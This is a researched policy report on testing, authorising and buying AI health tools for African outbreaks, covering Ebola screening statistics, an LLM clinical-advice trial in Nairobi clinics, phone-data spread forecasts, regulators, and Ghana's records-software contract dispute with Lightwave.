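Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition. With sensitivity Se, specificity Sp and prevalence p, it equals Se × p / (Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)). At 1% prevalence, uninfected people outnumber infected ones by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging 10% of them produces about ten false positives for every infected person. For half the flags to be correct at that prevalence, a tool with 90% sensitivity would need a specificity of about 99.1%.

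Prevalence may be 20% or more in an isolation ward during an outbreak, but 1% or far less at a border post. A supplier that tested its tool on the ward can truthfully advertise a positive predictive value of 69%. If prevalence at the border is 1%, staff who rely on that figure will stop eleven uninfected travellers for every infected one.

A tool with a low predictive value can still help health workers decide which alerts to visit first. Only about 0.4% of Beni's 194,768 Ebola alerts in 2018–2020 were real cases. A tool with 90% sensitivity and specificity would have flagged about 20,000 of the alerts, and fewer than 4% of those would have been real. That would still have cut the number of urgent alerts by nine-tenths. Health workers couldn't have safely dropped the remaining alerts, though, because about 80 of them would have been real cases.

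The harm from wrongly flagging a healthy person also depends on what happens next. In tuberculosis screening, the next step is usually a sputum test, which does the person no harm. In an Ebola outbreak, the person may be given a bed near people who have the virus and could be infected.

All these figures assume that testers know the tool's sensitivity (Se), which they can estimate only from infected people. The standard formula for the number of confirmed cases they need is 1.96² × Se × (1 − Se) / d², where d is the margin of error and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of five percentage points, they need about 139. At 1% prevalence, finding that many means testing nearly 14,000 people. Patients at one clinic also tend to resemble each other, so each adds less information than the formula assumes. A common sort of adjustment for this is to multiply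 by 1.5, which brings the total to about 21,000 people.

Uganda's entire 2026 outbreak had 20 cases. If a tool had caught 18 of them, its measured sensitivity would also have been 90%, but its true sensitivity could plausibly have been from 70% to 97%.

Testers must also give laboratory tests to some of the people the tool cleared. If they test only flagged patients, they won't find the cases the tool missed, and its sensitivity will look perfect. The laboratory test must be able to detect the virus causing the outbreak, which the standard test in Bunia could not.

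### The COVID-19 prediction models

Researchers built hundreds of models to predict or diagnose COVID-19, but tested most of them only on past data. Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues began a regularly updated review, *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, in 2020. Its final update assessed 606 new models, or tests of existing ones, that predicted who would catch COVID-19 or how ill patients would become. The reviewers rated 545 at high risk of bias, meaning readers could not trust the published accuracy, and only 29 at low risk. Two thirds included too few patients, and more than half tested performance badly or incompletely.

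Even the studies at low risk of bias show that accuracy can fall a long way when models are used on new patients. The reviewers compared C indexes, which measure the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a patient who deteriorates than to one who does not. A coin toss would score 0.5. In these studies, new models scored between 0.77 and 0.93, while existing models that researchers tried on other patients scored between 0.56 and 0.78. These were not all the same models, so the change of patients may not explain the whole gap.

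Models that read chest X-rays and CT scans did worse. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021) found 2,212 studies from January to early October 2020. They kept 62 after checking relevance and quality, and judged none of the models fit for clinical use. Some developers had taken their COVID-19 scans from adults and their comparison scans from young children with pneumonia, so a model could separate the two groups very well by learning to tell children from adults. Others merged public image collections without noticing that they overlapped, so the same scan could appear in both the training and test data.

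A small training sample is less of a problem for current AI, because a large language model has not learned medicine from a few hundred scans. But all the same testing mistakes are still possible. If the test cases were on the internet, the model may have been trained on them, which has the same effect as a duplicate scan. And a test that compares very sick patients with healthy volunteers makes any tool look good.

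### AI advice in Nairobi clinics

The most complete African example of the testing sequence comes from Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and an internship rather than a medical degree. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends visit notes, without the patient's identity, to a general-purpose OpenAI language model, which generates feedback on the diagnosis and treatment.

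In the first version of the tool, clinicians had to press a button to get advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an early safety audit in which Penda's own quality team examined 100 randomly chosen cases. The team rated 85 of the outputs at least four out of five and found none unsafe.

A panel of physicians later reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found potentially harmful advice in 115 of them (7.8%) and major safety concerns in 37 (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*). Penda's audit had found no harmful advice in 99 usable cases. If the panel's rate had applied then, the chance of that result would have been about 1 in 3,000, so luck doesn't explain the difference. The panel probably applied a stricter standard than Penda's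 staff, although the patients or the tool may also have changed. A ministry should have people outside the company grade the cases.

Some of the errors involved local context. The model expanded "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". It also called an oxygen reading of 95% abnormal, though such readings are normal in Nairobi, which is about 1,800 metres above sea level. A test in Boston would probably have missed both errors.

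The review also casts doubt on whether clinicians will catch the model's errors. Clinicians changed nothing in response to 62% of the outputs, yet 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations ended up wholly or partly in the final notes. In some cases the tool and the clinician may both have missed a dangerous possible diagnosis, since the panel counted failing to mention one as harmful advice. Such shared omissions would not support relying on clinicians to supervise the tool. However, Agweyu and colleagues found no patient who came to harm as a result, and the tool reduced a risk in the clinician's original notes in 118 encounters.

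Penda then rebuilt the tool to run in the background. It shows a green mark if it finds no problem, a yellow bell that the clinician may ignore, and a red warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. In early tests, incomplete patient histories triggered so many red warnings that the team had to relax the threshold to keep clinicians from learning to click past them.

Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics where some clinicians had the new version of the tool and others did not. Independent physicians who rated the visit notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of these clinicians' patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other clinicians' patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All but one of the study's 18 authors worked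 for Penda or OpenAI. The physicians also judged care from the written notes, and the tool encourages clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may reflect better documentation rather than better care. When a language model rated the notes instead, the reduction in treatment errors was 22%, which is a reason not to let one model grade another without checking its ratings.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that measured patients' health more directly. From April to July 2025, researchers assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool, enrolled 9,691 patients, and phoned them 3 and 14 days after their visits. Treatment failure, which included return visits with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care and missed diagnoses, occurred in 102 of 4,693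 patients (2.2%) whose clinical officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not.

Those raw rates slightly favour the clinicians without AI, but adjusting for clinic and clinician reverses the result. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, so the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The results probably differ because the two groups had different mixes of clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures are more common at clinics like Zimmerman, the raw totals make the tool look worse than it is. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted odds ratio ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial did not establish a benefit. Agweyu and colleagues put the plausible effect at between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

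The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, but not a much smaller effect. Detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would have required more than 100,000 patients. The tool did improve the quality of notes, and it cut spending on antibiotics by about 15 US cents per patient, while the model cost 4 cents per patient to run.

The trial's main limitation for outbreak use is that it excluded anyone who needed emergency stabilisation or referral on arrival, and its patients were ordinary visitors to urban clinics. A tool that improves the notes on coughs and rashes could still miss the one patient in several thousand who has a haemorrhagic fever. Another limitation is that the trial tested GPT-4o, and much stronger models were available by the time the results came out in June 2026. Trials now take longer than a model stays current, so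 a ministry needs a permanent, private set of local test cases to run on each new version.

The trial's safety arrangements would work well in an outbreak. An independent board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial, and the researchers had to report serious adverse events within 48 hours. Even so, a configuration error briefly gave some clinicians in the comparison group access to the tool. A ministry should expect mistakes like this and check the access logs for them.

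### Forecasting Ebola from phone movements

A forecast of where a disease will spread is easier to test than medical advice if its makers publish it with a date. Flowminder, a Swedish non-profit, published such a forecast for the DRC on 28 May 2026. The outbreak seemed to have begun in three health zones, Bunia, Mongbwalu and Rwampara. Flowminder used anonymised records from the phone company Vodacom Congo to follow subscribers who had been in any of these zones between 3 and 23 April, then ranked the zones they travelled to over the following month.

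Eight of the ranking's top ten zones had confirmed cases by 1 June, according to Flowminder's *Population movements from Bunia, Mongbwalu and Rwampara* (2026), and all ten did by the end of June, according to Reuters' *Health officials turn to mobile-phone data to track Ebola spread in Congo* (2026). This is a good result, but at least three of the ten already had confirmed cases when the ranking came out. The ranking also placed two affected zones much lower, Goma at 45th and Miti Murhesa at 127th.

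Kisangani, a port on the Congo River far from the first cases, is the better test. Flowminder's *Population movements to and from affected health zones* (2026), published on 29 June, covered the risk of infected people arriving in new areas. According to Flowminder's later report, *Population movements from the Tshopo health zones* (2026), the June analysis rated Kisangani at relatively high risk before it had any confirmed cases, and the first case followed shortly afterwards. Olivier Le Polain, a WHO epidemiologist, told Reuters that WHO strengthened its operations there before the first cases because the data suggested the virus could arrive sooner than expected. He also said that the risk to Kisangani was "not a huge surprise", so the phone data seem to have affected the timing of WHO's preparations more than the choice of city.

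In November 2026 the journal *Science* published a study by Dav Ebengo, Pierre Akilimali and colleagues that reconstructed the same early weeks. They combined records of confirmed infections with phone movements, travel times, access to health care and population figures. Gavi's *Could mobile phone data help predict where Ebola will spread next?* reports that movements in March, before anyone had recognised the outbreak, strongly predicted which health zones later had cases, while a zone's population size did not. Officials could have run the analysis on the day the DRC declared the outbreak.

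CIDRAP's *Human travel drove Ebola spread in DR Congo, outbreak reconstruction suggests* quotes two of the senior researchers as saying that movement data had predicted "almost perfectly" where the virus would appear next, but this was with hindsight. The number of affected health zones rose by only 12 between 10 May and 1 June, which is a small sample for testing a model. Recorded cases also depend on where people look for them. If well-connected zones got laboratories and investigators sooner, some remote zones that appear unaffected may have had unrecorded cases.

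The study's most useful finding for a poorer ministry is that publicly available travel-time data could identify areas at risk "with considerable accuracy", as Gavi puts it. Using such data requires no agreement with a phone company. *Utilizing general human movement models to predict the spread* (Kraemer, Golding and colleagues, 2019) had already found that general models of human movement can improve forecasts where local movement data are lacking. Straight-line distance is a poorer guide. CIDRAP reports that the risk fell with distance from the early centres up to 100 kilometres, then rose slightly between 150 and 200 kilometres, probably because people were travelling along established routes.

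Phone data therefore have to outperform the free travel-time map by enough to justify the effort of getting them. The privacy risk in this case was low because individual records never left Vodacom's premises. Limited coverage is a bigger weakness, since Vodacom has nearly 35% of the Congolese market and a zone where most people use another network may look more isolated than it is. Its records also give only a partial picture of travel across borders. Flowminder's ranking is essentially a count of travellers and hardly needs AI. A supplier offering an AI forecast should have to show that the forecast outperforms both that count and the travel-time map on the same dates.

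### Who has to approve an AI tool

Whether a regulator examines such evidence depends on the country and the tool. South Africa's medicines law includes software in its definition of a medical device. In 2025 the country's regulator, the South African Health Products Regulatory Authority (SAHPRA), published requirements for devices that use AI and machine learning.

Agweyu and colleagues report that Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board decided AI Consult was outside its remit. An ethics committee, two counties and the national science commission approved the trial as research, but they did not license the product for use afterwards. Kenya's Digital Health Agency could fill this gap through its certification scheme, but only if it tests the quality of medical advice as well as data exchange and security.

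Rwanda, Nigeria and Ghana each have an agency that regulates medical devices: the Rwanda Food and Drugs Authority, Nigeria's National Agency for Food and Drug Administration and Control, and Ghana's Food and Drugs Authority. A developer first has to establish whether its tool counts as a medical device. This is fairly clear for software that reads X-rays but much less clear for a language model that comments on a nurse's notes. Rwanda has also had a national AI policy since 2023, but such a policy sets priorities and does not approve individual products.

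A ministry decides which platforms public clinics use, so it can demand the same evidence from every AI health platform that affects patient care, whether or not the regulator covers it. It doesn't have to wait for legal definitions to be updated. It should also get the regulator's decision in writing, because a supplier may otherwise present "outside our scope" as if it meant "safe". The African Medicines Agency may eventually help countries share such reviews.

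WHO's *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health* (2023) recommends stronger evidence for riskier tools. It recommends that developers test models on data independent of the training data, and suggests randomised trials for the riskiest tools and prospective tests in real use for others. The guidance is not binding. WHO has been more specific about tuberculosis. Since 2021 it has recommended software as an alternative to human readers of chest X-rays for people aged 15 or over. That recommendation was based on years of X-rays paired with laboratory results, which are not available in a new outbreak.

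Ndembi and colleagues argue that African AI systems should also meet global reference standards. This would help ministries compare suppliers, but a good global score would not have shown that a model misread a Nairobi clinician's abbreviation.

### What an emergency authorisation should contain

An emergency authorisation is a temporary permission to use a product on less evidence than ordinary approval requires, with conditions and an end date. South Africa already has a legal route for this. Section 21 of its Medicines and Related Substances Act lets SAHPRA authorise an unregistered medicine or device for a limited period. For an AI tool the terms need to be unusually exact, because the supplier can change the product overnight. An authorisation for an imaginary Ebola triage tool might read like this:

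| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Product | Version 3.1 of the model, with its current instructions, in French and Swahili. Any change requires a new test. |
| Permitted use | Nurses at 12 named health centres may use it to decide which adults with fever to examine first. |
| Forbidden use | Nobody may discharge a patient or end a contact's follow-up because of a low score. |
| Evidence | In silent running, the tool flagged 131 of 145 confirmed cases (90%, plausible range 84% to 94%). |
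| Gaps | Nobody has tested it on children or pregnant women. |
| Supervision | The nurse records a judgement before seeing the score, and a clinician reviews every disagreement. |
| Reporting | Sites report serious harm within 48 hours. An independent board reviews the first 1,000 patients. |
| Suspension | Use stops if the tool misses five of any 20 consecutive confirmed cases. |
| End date | 90 days, or the end of the outbreak if that comes sooner. Renewal requires new data. |

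The nurse records a judgement first because people tend to shift their judgement towards a number they see on a screen, and because the ministry can then compare the nurse with the tool. The suspension rule balances the risk of suspending a good tool against the risk of keeping a bad one. A tool that still catches 90% of cases would miss five or more out of 20 about 4% of the time, by chance. If its sensitivity had fallen to 70%, it would miss that many about 76% of the time. Five missed Ebola cases is still a lot, so a clinician should investigate each one when it comes to light. The ministry should publish the whole document, including the gaps, so that a nurse can find out whether anyone has tested the tool on patients like hers.

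Supervision can loosen as evidence builds up. In October 2026, the US state of Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

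A ministry could copy this structure but would need different numbers. If the first 100 patients pass without a serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, and after 500 patients without one it could be as high as 0.6%. Those rates may be tolerable for low-risk treatments such as acne cream. But in Ebola screening at 1% prevalence, the first 100 patients would include one infected person on average, and more than a third of the time they would include none, so the tool could pass Utah's first stage without being tested on anyone who has the disease. Supervision in an outbreak should therefore loosen only after a set number of confirmed cases, such as the 139 needed for a reasonable estimate of sensitivity, however many patients that takes.

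### How long testing should take

Delaying an AI tool to test it can harm patients when an outbreak is growing quickly. In May 2026, Ebola cases in the DRC were doubling about every ten days, according to CIDRAP. At that rate, there would be about 18 times as many cases at the end of a six-week test as at the start. But the delay harms patients only if the tool works. Hospitals that held back from using the COVID-19 imaging models of 2020 lost nothing by waiting, if Roberts and colleagues were right that none of the models was fit for use.

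Testing is also fastest when the outbreak is largest. Between mid-August and early December 2026, the DRC confirmed about 70 cases a day. A tool running silently at sites that saw a tenth of those cases would have reached 139 confirmed cases in about three weeks. In Uganda, which had 20 cases, it would never have reached that number. A country with a small outbreak has to rely on tests from its neighbours, and should keep a clinician checking every output until the outbreak is over.

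How much testing a tool needs before its first use depends on what happens when it is wrong. A forecast that adds Kisangani to a list of cities to prepare wastes some money if the virus never arrives, so officials can use it from the first day and check its accuracy over time. A triage tool that can only move patients up the queue is nearly as safe, though if it moves up too many, the sickest wait longer. If a tool wrongly indicates that a patient needs no isolation or that a caller should stay at home, an infected person can spread the virus to a crowded household. This kind of tool should first be run without showing staff its results, then used under supervision, before anyone relies on it.

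AI tools should always be compared with the care that people would otherwise get, which may be poor. In the Nairobi safety review, 37% of the clinicians' notes raised a safety concern before the tool had given any advice. In a village with no nurse, an imperfect chatbot could be better than nothing, and a ministry that insists on the standard of a teaching hospital may leave people without any help. This is a good reason to test early in such places, but it hardly justifies skipping tests, because a tool that wrongly reassures people could keep them from travelling to a clinic.

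Much of the delay is administrative, and a ministry can deal with it between outbreaks. Ethics committees can approve a standard protocol in advance, with blanks for the disease and the tool. Laboratories can agree on which samples to test, and the ministry can choose the sites, appoint the safety board and set the suspension rule. Silent running could then start the day technicians connect the model, while the ministry decides whether to let any nurse see the model's output.

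## Buying a platform: procurement rules and contract terms

After testing an AI tool, a ministry still has to sign an agreement that determines who can copy the data, change the software or switch it off. In October 2025, a dispute with a supplier left many Ghanaian hospitals without their electronic records. That system mainly held ordinary patient files, but an agreement for AI has to settle the same questions of access, payment and ownership, along with a few others.

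### Ghana's contract with Lightwave

Class FM's *Lightwave E-Healthcare refutes Health Minister's claims over National E-Health System* (2025) reproduces a statement in which Lightwave E-Healthcare Solutions, a Ghanaian company, describes how it got a national contract with Ghana's health ministry. In April 2016 its American sister company signed a $6 million contract to put patient records software in 23 health facilities in the Central Region within 12 months, and it finished by December 2017. The ministry then negotiated the national contract with Lightwave, and the Public Procurement Authority approved it. The statement describes long negotiations and a value-for-money audit but mentions no rival bidders. The health minister said Parliament never considered the contract, according to Osei's *Infractions in NHIS system contract referred to Attorney General* (2025).

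The two sides signed the national contract in March 2019. Lightwave was to supply software and hardware, including an early-warning system for disease outbreaks, to 950 facilities within three years for $100 million. The ministry extended the contract to 2023 and then to 31 December 2024, MyJoyOnline reports. When it expired, about 450 facilities had the system and Lightwave had received about $77 million.

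A new government had taken over by the time the dispute became public. Its health minister, Kwabena Mintah Akandoh, offered Lightwave a maintenance agreement for the 450 facilities, on condition that it hand over the data and give the ministry administrator access. An administrator can create users, copy the database and lock other people out. *GHIMS gives state ownership of Ghanaian medical records*, from Ghana's Information Services Department, reports Akandoh's claim that Lightwave insisted on removing both conditions and switched the system off whenever it liked, which he called blackmail. By 29 October 2025 the system had been completely down for about two weeks. Hospitals returned to paper and had trouble verifying patients' health insurance cards, according to Graphic Online's *Health Ministers in public clash over $10.6m payment to Lightwave contractor* (2025).

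Lightwave denies nearly all of this. It says that the records belong to the ministry and sit on servers in the ministry's building in Accra, not in India as Akandoh claimed. It says it worked for eight months without a contract or pay, then returned the draft agreement with proposed changes and heard nothing more. By its count, 211 facilities were still using the system normally at the start of November, and it says others had disconnected it or blocked its support staff. The ministry's order to move to a replacement cannot have started the outage, which had already begun when the ministry issued the order on 28 October (Graphic Online, *Health Ministry rolls out new digital system after NHIS electronic platform disruptions*, 2025).

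Akandoh, his predecessor Bernard Okoe Boye and Lightwave all say the records belong, or should belong, to the state. But Lightwave says it licensed the software to the ministry only for the length of the contract. By that account, from 1 January 2025 the ministry owned millions of records but had no contractual right to run the program that managed them. Even if Lightwave had done nothing wrong, the ministry would have faced vendor lock-in, which is dependence on one supplier because leaving would mean losing data, software or service.

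### What the $77 million bought

| Basis | Money | Facilities | Cost per facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract as signed | $100 million | 950 | $105,000 |
| Akandoh's figures | $77 million | 450 | $171,000 |
| Okoe Boye's figures | $76.99 million | 461 | $167,000 |
| Okoe Boye's figures, without a $10.6 million advance | $66.39 million | 461 | $144,000 |
| Lightwave's figures, if the ministry also paid its $25 million claim for extra work | $102 million | 450 | $227,000 |

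These averages probably make the deal look worse than it was, because the contract priced facilities differently. It allotted $21 million to four teaching hospitals, or $5.25 million each, and $17 million to 646 health centres, or about $26,000 each. Lightwave says the ministry told it to start with the big hospitals. The 253 teaching, regional and district hospitals that it connected accounted for $72 million of the price. If the other 197 sites were all health centres, they were worth another $5 million, for a total of $77 million, almost exactly what the ministry paid.

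The contract also tied payment to milestones, and counting by these gives a different result. Lightwave says the ministry accepts that the company completed the six milestones of the first two years, worth $66.4 million. Okoe Boye calls the remaining $10.6 million an "unutilised advance", while Akandoh calls it an overpayment. Although Okoe Boye was defending the project, his description weakens Lightwave's position, because the company could not already have earned an advance it had not yet used.

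The third milestone covered 157 facilities. Akandoh told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that $11 million had been paid for it although only seven of the facilities had passed verification, Graphic Online reports. The argument about price depends largely on the other 150. If they are among the 450 connected facilities and never worked, the ministry paid about $257,000 for each of the 300 that did.

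The ministry says the contract required 13,172 laptops, while Lightwave says it required 9,544. Both agree that the company supplied 7,060. Akandoh put the hardware shortfall at no less than $18 million, while Bryt FM reported $29 million. If the ministry had published the contract with its list of equipment, anyone could have checked the required number of laptops.

The ministry was a poor customer too, if Lightwave's account is right. The contract gave the ministry 36 days to pay an invoice, but payment took ten months on average and never less than about five. The ministry paid in cedis, so Lightwave lost money as the currency fell. A supplier that expects late payment and currency losses will either raise its next price or work more slowly.

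### The replacement and the position in late 2026

The ministry replaced Lightwave's software with the Ghana Health Information Management System (GHIMS), which it says the state owns. Class FM's *MoH rolls out new digital system after NHIS platform breakdown* reports that Akandoh announced a four-week rollout and that the ministry chose Axon Information Systems as its implementing partner. Okoe Boye objected that GHIMS was also a private company's product, had reached fewer than five facilities and had never been piloted nationwide.

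The new design clearly improves on the old one by requiring suppliers to connect through a central exchange instead of directly to the health insurance billing system, so the ministry could replace a supplier without rebuilding that link. Akandoh also promised that companies could compete to connect the remaining 500 facilities. But the order to hospitals warned them not to use any other platform for patient or billing data (MyJoyOnline, 2025), which leaves rivals little to compete for beyond installation and equipment.

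Lightwave has asked for arbitration. It also complains that the ministry paid a competitor 10.45 million cedis to monitor Lightwave's work and never released the report (Class FM, *Lightwave accuses Health Minister of targeted fault-finding*). In March 2026, Lightwave sued Akandoh for defamation (Arthur, 2026, *Lightwave eHealth sues Health Minister over defamation claims*). The government has referred the contract to the Attorney General.

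In late November 2026, Akandoh told Parliament that the new supplier's system had worked for the past year and that the state fully owned its data, according to The New Statesman's *Health Minister addresses vendor failure and data management reforms* (2026). He was answering the opposition leader, who had reported that some hospitals were using paper folders again. The Herald's *Afenyo-Markin asks Health Minister to brief Parliament on hospital patient records* (2026) shows that the complaint was about current difficulties accessing patients' records. The opposition was also still demanding full disclosure of spending on GHIMS, according to Ghanaian Times' *Minority in parliament demands answers over shutdown* (2026). Until the government discloses this spending, nobody can compare the replacement's cost per facility with Lightwave's.

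Ghana could win its legal case. SuperLawGH's *GCNet loses GH¢4bn arbitration claim; Ghana awarded $2.2 million cost* reports that a tribunal in London rejected a claim by GCNet, which had run customs software at Ghana's ports. The government had ended a contract that several trade ministers had extended. But a favourable award years later would not help nurses who need a patient's allergy record the same day.

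### What auditors found in COVID-19 purchases

South Africa's health department hired a company on 16 April 2020, six weeks after the country's first case, to provide a national COVID-19 surveillance and case management system. The company had already supplied the government with a laboratory surveillance tool. The new six-month contract, worth R18.19 million, extended the tool to cover individual patients, their contacts, hospital beds and ventilators. According to the Auditor-General of South Africa's *First & Second Special Report* (2021), the agreement left the cost of future software licences unknown and had no terms on backing up data or managing changes to the software.

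The department was lucky with the licences, because the company kept working after the six months at no extra charge. But the auditors' second review found that weak project management and missing controls had left records incomplete and inaccurate, so managers relied on manual corrections.

The country's vaccination database had similar gaps. According to the Auditor-General of South Africa's *COVID-19 Vaccine Programme Special Management Report* (2022), it accepted any 13-digit number as an identity number, and the department had no proof that anyone had authorised changes to the software. South African identity numbers end in a check digit, so a few lines of code would have caught most typing errors. The auditors explained that the developers, working under pressure, had left the usual controls for the next phase.

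In Botswana, an audit found that the coordinator of the COVID-19 task force had signed a contract that only an accounting officer had the authority to approve, Business Weekly reports. The audit also recorded a purchase of software licences for 638,480 pula. Ghana's finance ministry paid a company called Smart Infraco 23.4 million cedis in May 2020 for a platform that let civil servants work remotely. The *Auditor General's Follow Up Report* found that the ministry had failed to withhold tax on this payment, and the company paid 1.49 million cedis three years later. A tax check cannot show whether civil servants used the platform, which is a more important question.

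Richer countries made similar mistakes. Brookes reported in *No proof COVIDSafe app developers were delivering* that the Australian agency behind the COVIDSafe app bypassed its usual selection process and failed to notice overpayments of nearly $400,000. CodeBlue (2023) reported that auditors in Malaysia found the government had bought the text-message service for its MySejahtera app without a formal contract.

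None of these audits concerned an AI tool, and the South African findings would be more serious if they had. Colleagues can usually see when someone has added a field to an ordinary form without permission, but an unannounced change to a model may alter which patients the tool misses without changing anything on the screen.

### From a need to a signature

If a ministry receives several thousand Ebola alerts a day and has teams to check only a few hundred, it should describe its need in those terms, including the number of alerts, the languages and what staff do now. It should not ask for "an AI surveillance platform", which is a product, and probably one that a vendor has already demonstrated to someone. A doctor and a data manager can write this one-page description in an afternoon. The ministry should have them do so even in an emergency, because the description is the only fair basis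 for rejecting a bad offer.

The next step is to check which systems the country already has. PATH's *Health data ecosystem mapping* describes five digital systems in Ghana's health sector, including Lightwave's, and notes that some of the country's systems do not exchange data. During an outbreak, adapting software that staff already know is usually the best choice, as it was in Guinea and the DRC. Building from scratch takes too long. Buying makes most sense for a specialised function, such as reading X-rays, that few ministries could develop themselves.

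Open-source software would have spared Ghana the licence problem, since a ministry can keep running it after any contract ends and can hire another company to maintain it. It would not have settled who held the administrator account or covered the cost of servers. Ghana's reporting system, built on the open-source DHIS2, went offline in October 2026 over an unpaid hosting bill. Proprietary software may still be the better buy if it does something no open-source tool can, or if the ministry has nobody to maintain the open-source one.

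The software around an AI model may be open while the model itself is not. Access to the weights, the internal numbers that training produces, matters most. If the weights are open, a ministry can keep one tested version on its own server for as long as it likes, but it needs the hardware and engineers to run it. A company that provides its model over the internet supplies both, but it can also alter or withdraw the model. A fixed version is worth some loss of ability for a triage tool that has just been through months of testing, but probably not for translating posters.

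Ordinary procurement law then requires a competition, for which a ministry can use standard tender documents. Ghana's Public Procurement Authority publishes one for information systems, *STD Procurement of IT Products* (2020), and the Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency, publishes another, *Procurement of Information Systems*. Some countries assess quality separately from price. Under the Ghana Digital Acceleration Project's *Revised Bidding Document Design Development and Maintenance of the eGovernment Portal* (2026), the buyer keeps the financial offers sealed until a second opening so that a low price cannot influence the technical scores. The buyer must also publish who ultimately owns the winning company. Each bidder must provide a bank guarantee of $100,000 or an insurance bond of $500,000, which discourages frivolous bids but also shuts out small local developers.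 For an AI tool, a better filter is to run every bidder's model on the same private set of local cases.

Ghana's law allows officials to award a contract directly to a single supplier on grounds of urgency, with the procurement authority's approval. Officials also use this provision outside epidemics. An entry in the Public Procurement Authority's *Contract Details* lists "urgency" as the reason for an $800,000 system to monitor gambling, with a year allowed for delivery. The US government's International Trade Administration warns exporters that many Ghanaian tenders are in effect sole-sourced. The gambling system's entry is still a useful model of disclosure, because anyone can look up the price, the winner and the stated reason.

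A health emergency can justify cutting a tender from months to days. The ministry can invite three companies to bid within 72 hours and test their tools on the fourth day. If only one company can do the work, officials should record why. Even then, they should still require conflict-of-interest declarations, have the company disclose its owners, and publish the contract.

Only an official with legal authority should sign the contract. To avoid Botswana's mistake, the ministry can name a deputy in advance for each authorised official who might be ill or travelling. An emergency contract should be short, perhaps 90 days, but it should fix the renewal price. South Africa's department agreed a price for the first six months but not for the period after that, while its hospitals were coming to depend on the system.

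### Delivery, payment and departure

Before accepting delivery, the ministry should confirm that people are using the platform. Delivered laptops and a login page are not enough. An inspector could check that staff at each site have entered patient data on at least 20 of the past 30 days. In an emergency, the ministry can accept a dozen sites at a time and let work continue at the rest. The inspector should not work for the supplier or a competitor. If Lightwave's complaint about its monitor is true, the ministry gave the company an easy reason to dismiss whatever the monitor found.

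Emergencies weaken a buyer's position most when it negotiates payment. Ghana's auditors found that the health ministry had paid ten suppliers of medical and protective equipment advances above the legal limit, worth $28 million and 9.9 million cedis. The ministry replied that few companies had stock and those that did demanded money first. This is a fair defence for masks in April 2020, but not for software, which cannot run out. A small developer may need cash for salaries, so a modest advance is reasonable if a bank guarantees it. After that, the ministry should pay quickly for each accepted site.

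The ministry and the supplier should also agree on a price for any change to the work before it begins. Lightwave says the ministry asked it to connect the records system to banks, pharmacies, the health insurer and the register of births and deaths, and now claims $25 million for work outside the contract. During an outbreak, officials will ask for extra features every week. A one-page order with a price and a signature is enough for each change, and the contract should state that the ministry owes nothing for a change without a signed order.

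Skipping approval at the start can delay payment later. In November 2026, the chairman of Ghana's parliamentary health committee said a health information supplier would be paid within days, now that a "regularization process" with the procurement authority was complete (Ghanamma, *Vendor for Ghana Health Information Management System to Be Paid Within Days*, 2026). To avoid such delays, a procurement authority could keep an officer on call during an outbreak and promise to decide on approvals within 24 hours.

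Before signing, the ministry should secure the right to keep using the software for a transition period after the contract ends, say 12 months, at a price set in the contract. If the contract ends during an outbreak, that period should start automatically. By the time Ghana's ministry had to negotiate its right to continued use, its contract had expired and the supplier had much more bargaining power.

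### Terms that answer known failures

| Term | What the contract should require | Failure behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Data export | The ministry can download the whole database every week, in a documented format with its code lists, without asking the supplier | Ghana's ministry had to demand records that everyone agreed the state owned |
| Administrator access | Two officials hold full administrator accounts from the first day, and the supplier cannot remove them | Ghana and Lightwave fought over access after the contract had ended |
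| Source code with a third party | An independent firm holds the code of every release and gives it to the ministry if the supplier closes, stops work or refuses to renew | Lightwave's licence ended with its contract |
| Notice of model changes | The supplier gives 30 days' notice, and the old version stays available until the ministry has tested the new one | South Africa's case management contract had no terms for managing changes |
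| Right to audit | Public auditors can inspect usage logs, invoices and subcontractors, and the ministry publishes their reports | Australia's agency missed overpayments, and Lightwave says it never saw the report on its own work |
| Payment on verified use | Each payment follows an independent check of named sites | In Ghana, $11 million went out with seven of 157 sites verified |
| Limits on reuse of data | The supplier uses records only to run the service, and needs separate written permission to train a model on them | A contractor in Ghana asked phone companies for unhashed mobile-money details |
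| Rehearsed exit | Once a year, one district works for a day from an exported copy on another system | Ghanaian hospitals went back to paper in 2025 |
| Later prices | The contract fixes licence and support fees for at least two renewals | South Africa's department did not know its future licence costs |

Contract terms can go unenforced. Lightwave says its contract provided for interest on late payments, which it never tried to collect, as well as inspection, performance security, warranties and compensation for delay. The most dependable terms are those the ministry can use without the supplier's cooperation. For example, an official who already has the administrator password and last week's copy of the database does not have to go to court to get them.

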